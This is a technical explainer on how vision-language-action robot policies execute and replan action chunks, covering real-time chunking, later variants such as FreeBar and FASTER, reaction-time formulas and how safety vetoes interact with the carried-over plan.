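# Interrupting action chunks from vision-language-action robot policies

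## Action chunks and what commits a robot to them

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot directly. It takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's joint readings, and outputs motion commands. Most current VLA policies output these commands in action chunks. An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions that the policy computes from a single observation and that the robot can carry out without running the policy again. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) reports that the company's models, including π0 and π0.5, use chunks of 50 actions, or one second of motion.

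Suppose an arm under such a policy is reaching across a table and has carried out 25 of the 50 actions when a person's hand enters its path. The policy computed the remaining 25, which cover half a second, from images that do not show the hand. The robot is committed to these actions mostly by how its software passes them on, then by the arm's momentum, and very little by the chunk itself.

### How noise becomes fifty actions

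The term VLA comes from RT-2, a model that Google announced in July 2023. Lee (2026) recounts in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that RT-2 received a prompt and a camera image and output a short string of numbers, which set one target position for the gripper. After the robot moved a few inches, RT-2 received a new image and repeated the process, so a hand in the way would have appeared in the next image.

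π0 works differently. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, joined a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters to a smaller network, the action expert, which generates a whole chunk by flow matching, a variant of the diffusion method behind many image generators. In training, the researchers mix demonstrated chunks with random noise in varying proportions, and the network learns which way to push the noisy numbers to bring them back towards the demonstration. At run time it starts from pure noise, 50 actions made of random numbers, and pushes n times:

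$$A^{\tau+1/n} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{n}\, v(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)$$

A is the chunk, o is the observation and v is the network's output. The counter τ measures denoising progress, not clock time, and runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (a finished chunk). π0 takes ten denoising steps. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) ran its successor, π0.5, with five steps in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*.

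All 50 actions change together at every denoising step, so in the standard procedure none is ready before the last step ends. The network encodes the observation once, before the first step, and reuses the result, so an event one millisecond after the camera frame cannot influence any action in the chunk. Cutting the number of steps does not save much time, because most of the time passes before denoising begins. On a consumer graphics card, Black, Brown and colleagues measured a total of 73 ms: 14 ms for encoding three images, 32 ms for processing the observation and 27 ms for all ten denoising steps.

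### Why policies output chunks

One reason to use chunks is that a policy can be too slow to call for every action. π0 controls most of its robots at 50 actions a second, or one every 20 ms. A policy that takes 73 ms per call could supply fewer than 14 a second if each call produced one action. With 25 usable actions per call, two calls a second are enough.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that chunks also help in simulators that wait for the policy, so speed cannot be the whole explanation. Another reason is temporal consistency. A policy samples from a range of plausible motions, and two calls in quick succession may pick different ones, such as a path above an obstacle and then a path below it. In a simulated kitchen, Zeng and colleagues watched a robot approach a light switch, veer off towards a knob and collide. Following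 one sample for a while suppresses such changes of course.

Zhao and colleagues (2023), who popularised chunking in robot imitation learning, gave two further arguments for it in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. Fewer decisions mean fewer chances for small errors to compound and carry the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered. Chunks also help a policy imitate pauses, since a policy that receives only the current observation has no information about how long the robot has been waiting. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the argument about errors a mathematical basis, but for systems in which deviations die out by themselves while the actions run.

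Zeng and colleagues tested these explanations against each other. They trained policies that saw only the last two camera frames, and varied how many actions the robot executed before looking again. With human demonstrations, success rose and then fell as that number grew. With artificial demonstrators that chose each action using only information the policy could also see, success was highest at or near a single action. Longer memory had a similar effect: on a furniture-assembly task with human demonstrations, policies that saw 16 or 20 past frames did best when they executed one or two actions per look. These results suggest that executing many actions per look mainly compensates for short memory, and that a robot does not need to do it in principle. However, the experiments used small specialist policies rather than VLAs. π0 conditions on the current observation alone, so a model of that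 kind will probably need to run many actions per look.

### The quantities that set the timing

Five quantities describe how a robot uses its action chunks. The values come from Black, Galliker and Levine's setup for running π0.5 on real arms.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | prediction horizon | number of actions in a chunk | 50 |
| Δt | control period | time between two consecutive actions | 20 ms |
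| s | execution horizon | number of actions executed between the start of one inference and the start of the next or, if the robot pauses to replan, before the pause | 25 |
| δ | inference latency | time from sending an observation to receiving its chunk | 109 ms (static robot), 139 ms (mobile robot) |
| d | inference delay | δ counted in control periods | about 6 |

The latencies include more than the time spent running the model. Of the mobile robot's 139 ms, the model takes 97 ms, the network connection takes 21 ms, and resizing images and other overhead take the rest. The latencies are also for real-time chunking, which adds some computation. Without it, the model takes 76 ms instead of 97 ms.

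Li, Han and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* that H and s are independent choices. For example, a policy may predict a full second of actions and the robot may use a fifth of it. The names for these quantities vary. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, has a setting called `execution_horizon`, but according to Hugging Face's *Real-Time Chunking (RTC)*, it controls how many steps the new chunk should keep consistent with the old one, rather than s.

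### Pausing to compute, or computing on the move

In synchronous execution, the robot carries out s actions, stops, sends a new observation and waits for the next chunk. Physical Intelligence ran π0 and π0.5 this way for their published results, so every chunk began from rest. With s = 25, the hand in the example arrives just as the robot is about to discard the other 25 actions and take a new picture. If the hand had arrived after the fifth action, the arm would have carried out 20 more, lasting 0.4 seconds, before the robot used a new camera image. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) shows a harmless case of the same problem, in which a robot misses its grasp and carries out the rest of the chunk with nothing in its gripper.

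The pauses between chunks slow the robot down and change its motion in ways that are absent from the training data. Asynchronous execution removes them by computing the next chunk while the current one runs. If inference takes six action steps (d = 6) and starts after action 25, the robot carries out actions 26 to 31 of the old chunk while it waits. It then joins the new chunk at the seventh action, because the first six cover time that has already passed. If the two chunks differ at that point, the arm jerks. Real-time chunking avoids this by fixing the first d actions of the new chunk, called the frozen prefix, to the old chunk's values and generating the rest to fit them.

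A robot can move continuously and still react slowly. *FASTER* (2026) finds that earlier real-time methods often overlook or misunderstand reaction speed. If the hand appears just after the robot has captured the observation for the new chunk, the arm runs six old actions and then several new ones, all computed from observations captured before the hand appeared.

### From the policy server to the motors

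An action passes through several programs before it reaches a motor, and different people and programs can change it at each step.

An action chunk begins on the policy server, often a separate computer with a powerful graphics card. While the server is still denoising, a change to the procedure can alter any action in the chunk. Once the server has sent its reply, it can no longer change the chunk. In openpi, Physical Intelligence's code for running its models, the reply is an array of numbers. According to a comment in the sample program for the client, the robot's side, one typically needs to call the policy only every N steps and can run the actions in between open-loop (without regard to new observations).

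The action queue is a buffer on the robot's side that holds actions the policy has generated but the client has not yet sent to the robot's controller. The client that Hugging Face describes takes actions from this queue while the next chunk is on its way. When the chunk arrives, the client either replaces the overlapping actions or blends them with the new ones. A program that can overwrite queued actions to improve motion can also delete them for safety. Discarding all the remaining actions is called a flush. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* also describes a mode in which an operator pauses the policy with the space bar, and an optional function that lets a developer process actions before they reach the robot.

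Some systems check a chunk before it reaches the controller. PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior* describes how its control software, MoveIt Pro, tests every point of a chunk against the joint limits and known obstacles, and rejects a chunk that fails. The software keeps monitoring the scene during the run and stops the robot if a new object appears. The hand in the example would stop this arm only if a sensor had added it to the software's model of the scene. The software doesn't apply these checks to commands for a simple gripper. It only clips them to the gripper's range, so the policy can still make the gripper drop what it holds.

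The low-level controller then turns targets into motor effort. *π0.5* (2025) describes simple PD controllers, which drive each joint according to the gap between target and measurement, and damp the motion. The system uses no trajectory planning or collision detection, so the controllers follow bad targets just as they follow good ones. If targets stop arriving, an arm under position control settles at the last position it received. The wheeled bases of the π0.5 robots take velocity targets, and a base that keeps following its last target keeps rolling unless its controller has a timeout. MoveIt Pro's controller holds a stretch of trajectory, so flushing a queue further up does not stop the motion until the software also cancels that stretch.

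Finally, the robot itself has protections. Black, Galliker and Levine tried to smooth the joins between successive chunks by averaging them. With 100 ms or more of added latency, the arms oscillated so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop, which the policy did not command.

### What "committed" means

Roboticists speak of a robot as committed to the actions ahead of it, and the word covers three different situations.

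The client executes s actions from each chunk by convention. Nothing in a 50-action chunk requires the client to execute the 24th action or stop after the 25th. The client could request a new chunk after ten actions, or send none of them.

A program can withhold the actions in the frozen prefix, even though Black, Galliker and Levine describe them as guaranteed to execute. The calculation of the new chunk assumes they will run, because the new chunk starts where they end. But they leave the buffer one per control period like any other actions, and withholding them doesn't harm the robot. It does spoil the chunk in preparation, which now continues a motion that never took place, so the program has to discard that chunk and request another from wherever the arm ends up. The frozen prefix lasts 120 ms at d = 6, and about 320 ms with the 200 ms of added latency that the same researchers tested.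 320 ms is a long time to leave an arm moving towards a hand in order to keep the join between chunks smooth.

A robot's momentum commits it to some further motion that no program can cancel. An arm moving at speed v, whose brakes or motors can slow it at a rate of at most a, travels at least v²/2a further whatever the software orders. Of the three commitments, only momentum limits a well-built veto. Detecting the hand and passing the order down to the controller also take time, but engineers can shorten those delays.

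### The judge and the veto

A judge is any component outside the policy that decides whether motion may continue, from a distance sensor to a vision-language model that watches the scene. MoveIt Pro's scene monitor, the protective stop that halted the oscillating arms, and the operator at the space bar are all judges. A veto is a judge's command not to continue the current chunk as planned.

A policy that replans receives a new observation only when its schedule of s and d allows. It then samples a new chunk, which may or may not steer around the hand, depending on what the policy learned about hands in training. Real-time chunking also pulls the new chunk towards the old motion. A judge, by contrast, can trigger a stop in any control period without a plan for finishing the task. But it responds only to what it measures, and PickNik warns that no check can determine whether a policy is about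 to do something reasonable.

A veto must also stay in force after the arm stops. When a chunk is late in MoveIt Pro, the robot pauses and looks exactly like one that a judge has stopped. It moves again without warning as soon as the chunk arrives, and PickNik tells users never to treat such a pause as safe to approach. Flushing the queue alone leaves the robot in much the same condition, because the next chunk will refill it, so the veto must also keep that chunk from restarting the motion.

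## How real-time chunking joins a new chunk to the old one

If a robot computes its next chunk while moving, the new chunk may take a different route from the old one. In an example from Black, Galliker and Levine, the robot is following a path above an obstacle. Seven control periods after inference began, a new chunk arrives that passes below the obstacle. Either route would work, but switching as soon as the chunk arrives requires an acceleration unlike anything in the policy's training data.

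An older remedy, temporal ensembling, comes from the paper by Zhao and colleagues that popularised chunking. The robot keeps several overlapping chunks and executes the average of their actions for the current moment. This makes the jump smaller, but the average of a route above an obstacle and a route below it can lead straight into the obstacle. Averaging also delays corrections. *Start Right, Arrive Right* (2026) notes that when a robot is recovering from a mistake, older chunks may prolong the previous motion while newer ones correct it, so the average falls between the two.

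While the policy is generating a new chunk, real-time chunking makes it fit the old one. Black, Galliker and Levine borrowed the idea from inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. In real-time chunking, the old chunk serves as the existing part, and the policy fills in the actions that follow. The method needs no retraining and works with any policy that generates chunks by diffusion or flow matching.

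### The inference loop

Two routines share the current chunk. The robot's controller calls one of them every control period to collect the next action and hand over the latest observation. The other runs in a background thread and repeats this cycle:

1. Wait until the robot has executed a minimum number of actions since the last inference began (25 in the tests on real robots).
2. Copy the latest observation and the actions that remain in the current chunk.
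3. Estimate the inference delay d as the largest of the last ten measured delays.
4. Generate a new chunk, steering it towards the copied actions. Meanwhile the controller keeps taking actions from the old chunk.
5. Swap in the new chunk as soon as it is ready, skip the actions whose time has passed, and record the actual delay.

With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, the robot starts each new chunk at action 6, counting from 0, and switches to the next one after action 30, so it never runs the last 19 actions.

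The delay estimate is deliberately pessimistic. If it were too low, the robot would start the new chunk at a point past the frozen prefix, where the new plan may already differ from the old one. An estimate that is too high only freezes a few more actions than necessary. This still reduces safety, because at one inference every half second, a single slow reply from the server lengthens the frozen prefix for about five seconds. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), which describes a robot model that uses real-time chunking, instead takes the average of the past ten inference times. A single slow reply then affects the estimate less, but the estimate is too low whenever a reply is slower than usual.

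The execution horizon must satisfy d ≤ s ≤ H − d. It must be at least d because the loop cannot start another inference until the current one finishes, and the robot executes d actions in that time. It can be at most H − d because the H − s actions left when inference starts must last until the new chunk arrives. For d = 6, s can range from 6 to 44, and for d = 16, from 16 to 34. At s = 25, the leftover actions last half a second, so the robot runs out of actions if the server takes longer than that.

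### The correction at each denoising step

Real-time chunking keeps the denoising formula that π0 uses and adds a second term to the network's output v:

$$A^{\tau+1/n} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{n}\left( v(A^{\tau}, o, \tau) + \min\!\left(\beta, \frac{1-\tau}{\tau\, r_\tau^2}\right) g \right)$$

$$g = (Y - \hat{A}^1)^{\top}\, \mathrm{diag}(W)\, \frac{\partial \hat{A}^1}{\partial A^{\tau}}, \qquad \hat{A}^1 = A^{\tau} + (1-\tau)\,v, \qquad r_\tau^2 = \frac{(1-\tau)^2}{\tau^2 + (1-\tau)^2}$$

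Y is the old plan, meaning the actions that remained when inference began. W contains one weight per action, which sets how closely that action should match Y. Â¹ is an estimate of the finished chunk, made by extrapolating from the network's current output to the end of the generation process in a single step.

At each step, the program subtracts this guess from the old plan and multiplies the difference by the weights. It then works backwards through the network to find how the noisy chunk must change to bring the guess closer to the old plan. This calculation, called backpropagation, is also used to train networks, and it accounts for the 21 ms that real-time chunking adds to π0.5.

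The fraction in the first formula sets the strength of the correction and simplifies to (τ² + (1 − τ)²) / (τ(1 − τ)). It is infinite at τ = 0, so the algorithm caps it at β, which Black, Galliker and Levine set to 5. Over five denoising steps, the strengths are therefore 5, 4.25, 2.17, 2.17 and 4.25. The cap affects only the first step, and the correction towards the old plan is nearly as strong at the last step as at the first.

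Image generators often take a hundred steps and don't need such a cap. The researchers found that with only five steps, a high cap made the chunks jerkier and eventually made them diverge, while caps above 5 brought no benefit in simulation. Hugging Face recommends a cap of 10 for policies that take ten steps, and *RynnBrain 1.1* uses the same value.

### How far the old plan reaches

The first d actions get a weight of 1. The correction only brings them close to the old values, so "frozen" is slightly too strong a word. The remaining difference does no harm because the robot runs the old chunk's copies of those actions anyway.

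A mask that covers only the frozen prefix, called a hard mask, often fails to keep the new chunk on the old route. When d is small, too few actions pull on the chunk, and the policy can still choose the other side of the obstacle. Black, Galliker and Levine therefore use a soft mask, which extends the pull to all H − s actions that the two chunks have in common and lets it fade:

$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\[2pt] c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\[6pt] 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}$$

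For H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, the denominator of c is 20. Action 6 has c = 19/20, which gives a weight of about 0.88.

| Action in the new chunk | Time after the observation | Weight of the old plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0–100 ms | 1 |
| 6 | 120 ms | 0.88 |
| 10 | 200 ms | 0.49 |
| 15 | 300 ms | 0.19 |
| 20 | 400 ms | 0.04 |
| 25–49 | 500 ms and later | 0 |

The weight scales the correction to an action while the network's own output v acts on the same action, so a weight of 0.88 does not make the action 88% old plan. Even actions with zero weight are partly constrained, because the network generates the chunk as one connected motion and the later actions have to follow from the earlier ones.

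LeRobot lets the user shorten the window with `execution_horizon`, which is typically set between 8 and 12. At 10, the pull ends at action 10 rather than action 25. The user can also choose an exponential fade, a linear fade, full weight over the whole window, or no pull beyond the delay. Hugging Face says a longer window gives smoother transitions but may make the robot less reactive.

### What the experiments measured

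Black, Galliker and Levine first tested the method in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator, on 12 tasks involving motions such as throwing, catching and balancing. The policies controlled forces rather than positions, so they could not hold still while computing. The researchers also added random noise to the actions, so the policies had to keep correcting their motions. The policies were small and produced chunks of eight actions. The tests covered delays of zero to four control periods, with 2,048 attempts per data point.

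Real-time chunking performed better under delay than the alternatives. Its lead over bidirectional decoding widened as the delay grew, even though that method generated 64 candidate chunks each time and picked one that fit the old plan. Temporal ensembling did badly even without delay. The soft mask beat the hard mask mainly when the delay was short. Real-time chunking also solved more tasks the more often it replanned, so in these tasks, keeping new chunks close to the old plan did not cancel the benefit of newer observations.

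The researchers then ran π0.5 on two-armed robots with six tasks: lighting a candle with a match, plugging in an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a mixed batch of laundry and putting dishes in a sink. They tested the normal latency, where d was about 6, and added delays of 100 ms and 200 ms, which raised d to about 11 and 16. They ran each method ten times on each task at each latency it could handle, for a total of 480 episodes and 28 hours of robot time.

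The researchers scored each method by throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. Added latency did not reduce the throughput of real-time chunking, while synchronous execution got steadily slower. The difference between the methods was statistically significant at both added latencies. Real-time chunking stayed ahead even after the researchers subtracted the time synchronous execution spent paused, which suggests that real-time chunking also made fewer mistakes. It had a large advantage in final score on the candle task, the only task that allowed no second attempt.

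The team tested two versions of temporal ensembling. One replanned every 25 actions, and the other replanned as often as it could, so that at least two chunks always overlapped. Both worked at the normal latency, but both caused the oscillations and protective stops described above when the team added 100 ms. A smoothing method can therefore trigger such a stop even when there is no hazard in the scene.

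Real-time chunking showed less advantage in another laboratory's tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, ran π0 on a Franka arm at 15 actions a second. Temporal ensembling did not make this arm shake, and it scored close to real-time chunking. On a grasping task of medium difficulty, temporal ensembling completed 87% of the steps and real-time chunking 85%. When the team added latency on their hardest task, the performance of real-time chunking dropped markedly, while plain switching (running each new chunk as it arrives, with no attempt to match the old one) was less affected. They suggest that the robot switched chunks less often at high latency, which left fewer joins to smooth, and that the corrections then did more harm than good. Real-time chunking also added 55 to 64 ms of latency on their hardware. The immunity to latency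 found on Physical Intelligence's robots and tasks therefore may not hold on others, and an engineer with a slower arm would need to measure it again.

None of the six real-world tasks required the robot to follow an object that moved by itself. But Li and colleagues have since run the method on a conveyor belt, where it matched a method with lower latency.

### Cheaper and better-trained ways to continue a motion

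Real-time chunking corrects the actions of a policy that was not trained to continue a motion already under way, and each correction adds computing time. Later methods try to remove one or both of these drawbacks.

In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) draw a random delay d during training, show the network the first d actions of a demonstrated chunk without noise, and train it to denoise only the rest. On the robot, the network receives the frozen prefix as an input and no longer needs correction. With π0.6, a successor to π0.5, this cut total latency from 135 to 108 ms. In Kinetix, the trained version did better than the original at delays of two or more periods and very slightly worse at delays of zero and one. The two versions performed about equally at building cardboard boxes and making espresso.

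The engineer has to choose the range of delays before training. Black, Ren and colleagues used delays of up to ten periods, or 200 ms. Their method also has no soft mask, so only the prefix ties the new chunk to the old plan. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores a soft window beyond the prefix and trains the policy with it.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, kept the correction at run time but removed the backpropagation. Their method, FreeBar, measures the weighted gap E between the guessed chunk and the old plan, and pushes the chunk directly along the difference between them:

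$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i \lVert \hat{A}^1_i - Y_i \rVert^2, \qquad g_i = w_i\,(Y_i - \hat{A}^1_i)$$

$$\tilde{v} = v + \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left( \frac{\alpha E/(1-\tau) - g^{\top} v}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \epsilon},\; 0 \right)$$

If the network's output v already closes the gap fast enough, λ is zero and FreeBar makes no correction. Otherwise, it adds just enough correction along g to reach the required rate. For a given gap, that rate rises towards the end of denoising, so the requirement constrains the network's output only loosely in the early steps and tightly in the last ones. The constants α and ε set how strict the requirement is and prevent division by zero. The weights w resemble the soft mask. They are 1 for the first d actions, then fade until the execution horizon by default.

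FreeBar's barrier only keeps the new chunk close to the old one and does not protect against obstacles. The name could mislead someone checking a robot for safety, because FreeBar takes its mathematics from control barrier functions, which engineers normally use to keep a machine out of dangerous states.

On an ordinary graphics card with ten denoising steps, FreeBar took 86 ms for π0 and 93 ms for π0.5, which is 35 to 38% less time than the 133 and 150 ms that real-time chunking took. Yu and colleagues' summary gives a reduction of over 45%, which matches their simulated kitchen tasks with a different model, GR00T. When π0.5 sorted moving objects on a conveyor belt, FreeBar succeeded in 83 to 93% of attempts, depending on the execution horizon, compared with 77 to 83% for real-time chunking and 63 to 77% for plain switching. Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so some of the gaps are only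 one or two attempts. In Kinetix at the longest delay, the success rates were 68% for FreeBar, 61% for real-time chunking and 49% for plain switching. In the simulated kitchen, the methods' results were much closer, and a variant of FreeBar that pulled equally hard over the whole window sometimes did worse than plain switching.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues see a different flaw in asynchronous execution. A policy learns to produce complete chunks, but the robot skips the first d actions of each new one, so the rest of the chunk continues from actions the robot never took. Their method, masked action chunking, adds a few small layers to a trained policy and trains them with many random values of d, leaving the first d actions out of the error score. As training goes on, they also replace the demonstrated actions in the network's input with the policy's own predictions, which resemble what it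 will encounter on the robot. At run time, the program copies the frozen prefix into the chunk at every denoising step, which takes no extra time.

In Kinetix, the success rate of masked action chunking fell from 89% with no delay to 78% at a delay of four periods, while that of plain switching fell from 83% to 45%. On the hardest grasping task with the Franka arm, masked action chunking completed 81% of the steps, compared with 75% for real-time chunking and 46% for plain switching.

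*DiscreteRTC* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) replaces flow matching with a policy that represents each action as a few tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The policy starts with every token hidden and reveals some at each step. Because it is trained to fill in hidden tokens from visible ones, it can continue an old plan without any special preparation. The program copies in the tokens of the frozen prefix, and the policy reveals the rest. This takes about 0.7 times the computation of generating a chunk from scratch, compared with about 1.7 times for real-time chunking with flow matching. In a task where a robot arm defends against fast air-hockey shots, the team reports a success rate 65% higher than with real-time chunking and 30% higher than with the training-time version, over 20 attempts each.

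DiscreteRTC can also stop before it has revealed the whole chunk and use the partly revealed remainder to guide the next inference. In the team's tests, the policy usually revealed more tokens than it needed to, so more of the next chunk was already fixed and less of it could change.

### The pull on a chunk that follows a veto

All these methods rest on the assumption that the old plan is worth continuing. A veto means that it is not.

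Suppose a hand enters the arm's path and a judge vetoes the motion just before the next inference begins. The new observation shows the hand. In the formula for real-time chunking, that observation affects v, the network's own output, but not the target Y, which is the vetoed plan, or the weights W, which depend only on H, s and d. With the values in the table, the correction pulls the new chunk towards the vetoed motion at full weight for the first 120 ms and at a falling weight until 500 ms. If v points away from the hand, the correction opposes it, and the formula alone does not determine which has the larger effect.

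This is an inference from the mathematics. None of these teams vetoed a motion and then measured where the next chunk went.

The closest evidence comes from *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), whose policies use training-time conditioning. In one example, a robot reaches for a bottle and misses. With the recent actions as a prefix, the policy carries on to the bin with an empty gripper. Without the prefix, the same policy responds to the missed grasp, though its motion is less smooth. In a T-shirt folding test, a robot finished 5 of 10 attempts with a four-action prefix and 8 of 10 with a one-action prefix. Ten attempts per prefix length are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the bottle example shows that a few old actions can outweigh the camera images, even without a soft mask. The team uses this effect when an operator hands control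 back to the policy. The software passes on the operator's last few actions as the prefix, which helps the operator choose what the policy does next.

In *React When You Need To* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an operator held a hand in the path of an arm that was carrying a cube, and moved the hand back into the path whenever the arm went around it. The team's method, which starts a new inference as soon as the scene changes, succeeded in 95% of attempts on average across this and two other settings. Real-time chunking was among the competing methods, the best of which averaged 40%. The pull towards the old plan may not explain this result, however. Real-time chunking ran inference on a fixed schedule, once every 28 actions, or almost a second, so the policy may have received its images too late. The team's method also blends each early chunk with the old one, starting from full weight on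 the old actions, and it still steered around the hand, so a pull towards the old plan does not always stop a policy from avoiding an obstacle.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem in general terms when they list FreeBar's limitations. They say that its results depend on a reliable old plan, and that forcing the start of a new chunk to match that plan reduces reactivity when the scene changes quickly.

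The safest way to build a veto is to keep the vetoed plan out of the next inference. In Hugging Face's sample program, the client fetches the leftover actions from the queue before every inference and passes them to the policy as `prev_chunk_left_over`. After a veto, the client should instead pass the actions the robot will actually execute, such as a controlled slowdown. If the arm is already at rest, the client can pass none, because there is no motion to join. Turning off the soft part of the mask is not enough, because the first d actions keep their full weight.

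## Choosing the chunk length: how soon the policy itself can react

Without a judge, a robot can respond to a hand in its path only when the policy produces a new chunk from a new observation. How soon that happens depends on the execution horizon s, which an engineer can change in the client's settings, and the inference latency δ, which is harder to change.

### From an event to the first action that reflects it

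Reaction time is the time from an event to the first action that takes account of it. It consists of the wait until the robot next captures an observation, plus the latency δ before the resulting chunk arrives. In asynchronous execution, the robot captures an observation every s control periods. If the event is equally likely at any moment, the wait can be anything from zero to sΔt. *FASTER* therefore describes the reaction time as a uniform distribution:

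$$T_{\text{async}} \sim \mathcal{U}(\delta,\; \delta + s\,\Delta t)$$

In synchronous execution, the robot also pauses for δ between chunks, so its observations are δ + sΔt apart:

$$T_{\text{sync}} \sim \mathcal{U}(\delta,\; 2\delta + s\,\Delta t)$$

The mean is halfway between the two limits. With δ = 120 ms and Δt = 20 ms, which are close to the values for π0.5, the formulas give these times:

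| Execution | s | Shortest | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | 6 | 120 ms | 180 ms | 240 ms |
| Asynchronous | 25 | 120 ms | 370 ms | 620 ms |
| Asynchronous | 44 | 120 ms | 560 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Synchronous | 6 | 120 ms | 240 ms | 360 ms |
| Synchronous | 25 | 120 ms | 430 ms | 740 ms |

The policy takes longest to react when a hand appears just after the camera has captured a frame. At s = 25 in asynchronous execution, the robot then carries out 25 actions before the next frame and six more while it waits for the chunk computed from that frame. None of these 31 actions takes account of the hand, and an arm moving at half a metre per second covers 31 cm in that time. A safety assessment should use this longest time rather than the mean, because a hand can appear at the worst moment.

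Asynchronous execution makes a robot's motion smoother but its reactions only slightly faster. At a given s, it shortens the mean reaction time by half the latency, which is 60 ms here, whereas reducing s from 25 to 6 shortens it by 190 ms.

The formulas assume a constant latency and give the first action that could reflect the event. The robot's visible response may come later, because a chunk that arrives between two control periods has to wait for the next period, and the soft mask in real-time chunking pulls the first new actions towards the old plan. The arm is still moving when it begins to respond, so it takes longer still to come to a standstill.

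The prediction horizon H appears in neither formula. Policies with H = 50 and H = 20 both take 120 to 320 ms to react if the robot executes ten actions per chunk and the latency is the same. H matters only because s can be at most H − d. With d = 6, the robot can execute at most 14 actions per chunk if H = 20, and 44 if H = 50.

When s is at its lower limit, each inference starts as soon as the previous one ends, and the longest reaction time is about 2δ. Reacting faster requires a policy that delivers its first actions sooner.

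### Delivering the first actions sooner

Standard flow matching finishes all the actions of a chunk together, at the last denoising step. *FASTER* lets the robot start on the first ones earlier. The paper fine-tuned π0.5 on its own robot tasks and examined how each action changed during denoising. Roughly the first ten actions of a chunk took a straighter path from noise to their final values, and a few steps were enough to estimate them well. This makes sense, since the robot's current position leaves far fewer options for the next 20 ms than for the next second.

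The method gives every action its own finishing point. If τ again runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (a finished chunk) over n steps, action i is ready when τ reaches

$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\left(\frac{i}{H-1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The researchers set α to 0.6. With ten denoising steps and H = 50, action 0 is ready after one step, action 10 after five, action 24 after seven and action 49 after ten. If the chunk has a frozen prefix, the count starts at the first action after the prefix. The server sends each action as soon as it is ready and stops denoising once it has finished the s actions that the robot will use. The policy needs fine-tuning for this, with half the training examples following the new schedule and half the old one.

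The team measured the effect with two VLA policies on a fast and a slow graphics card, at 30 actions per second and with s as small as each setup allowed. The table compares ordinary asynchronous execution with FASTER.

| Policy and graphics card | Time to first action | Smallest s | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | 80 → 62 ms | 3 → 3 | 130 → 112 ms |
| π0.5, RTX 4060 | 303 → 239 ms | 10 → 8 | 470 → 372 ms |
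| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 114 → 45 ms | 4 → 2 | 180 → 78 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 400 → 129 ms | 12 → 6 | 600 → 229 ms |

The tenfold acceleration claimed in the paper is a reduction in the number of denoising steps before the first action. For π0.5, the time to first action falls by a factor of only 1.3, because the policy still has to process the images and the instruction before denoising starts. X-VLA gains more because its action expert accounts for more of the total time.

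The researchers also had π0.5 play table tennis. They gave a full point for a strong return and half a point for a weak one, and averaged 15 attempts per method. On the faster card, synchronous execution scored 0, plain asynchronous switching 0.20, training-time conditioning 0.53 and FASTER 0.80. Plain switching and training-time conditioning have the same reaction time, so training-time conditioning's higher score comes from smoother joins between chunks. FASTER's lead over training-time conditioning is less certain because their confidence intervals overlap. The faster sampling lowered success by less than one percentage point on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with stationary objects.

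The same team chose the longest available horizon (46 or 47 actions on the faster card) for picking up drinks and folding towels, to keep the motion smooth. By the formula, those robots could take about 1.6 seconds to react. The choice of horizon alone can therefore make a policy react slowly even if it is capable of reacting fast.

### Why the shortest horizon is not always best

Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, explain what a robot loses when it replans more often. They compare two policies that receive the same number of past observations but execute chunks of different lengths, and look at the last action of a chunk. The policy with the shorter horizon has observed more recent states. The policy with the longer horizon is still following a plan based on earlier ones, such as a decision to pass an obstacle on the left. If D is the longer-horizon policy's error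 minus the shorter-horizon policy's error, then

$$a_{\text{recent}} - q_{\text{past}}\, e_{\text{past}} \;\le\; D \;\le\; q_{\text{recent}}\, e_{\text{recent}} - a_{\text{past}}$$

Here, a is what a policy gains from information that only it has. A policy without that information has to guess it. The highest probability of a wrong guess is q, and the largest error a wrong guess can cause is e.

If nothing unexpected happens, the longer-horizon policy can infer the recent states from its own actions, so q_recent is close to zero, D is negative and the longer horizon is better. If the scene changes unpredictably and the distant past matters little, D is positive and the shorter horizon is better. A hand entering the workspace is one such unpredictable change. But no hand enters during most of a robot's working time, so a horizon tuned for average success will tend to be too long for reacting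 to one.

The researchers tested this with a simulated walk along a line of 11 positions, in which the demonstrator always paused halfway. Without noise, the learner imitated the pauses best with a horizon of ten actions. With moderate noise the best horizon was five, and with strong noise it was one. A simulated robot that pushed a T-shaped block showed the same reversal. Without noise, it succeeded in 64% of attempts when it executed whole chunks and 49% when it replanned at every action. With the strongest noise, it succeeded in 13% with whole chunks and 30% with replanning.

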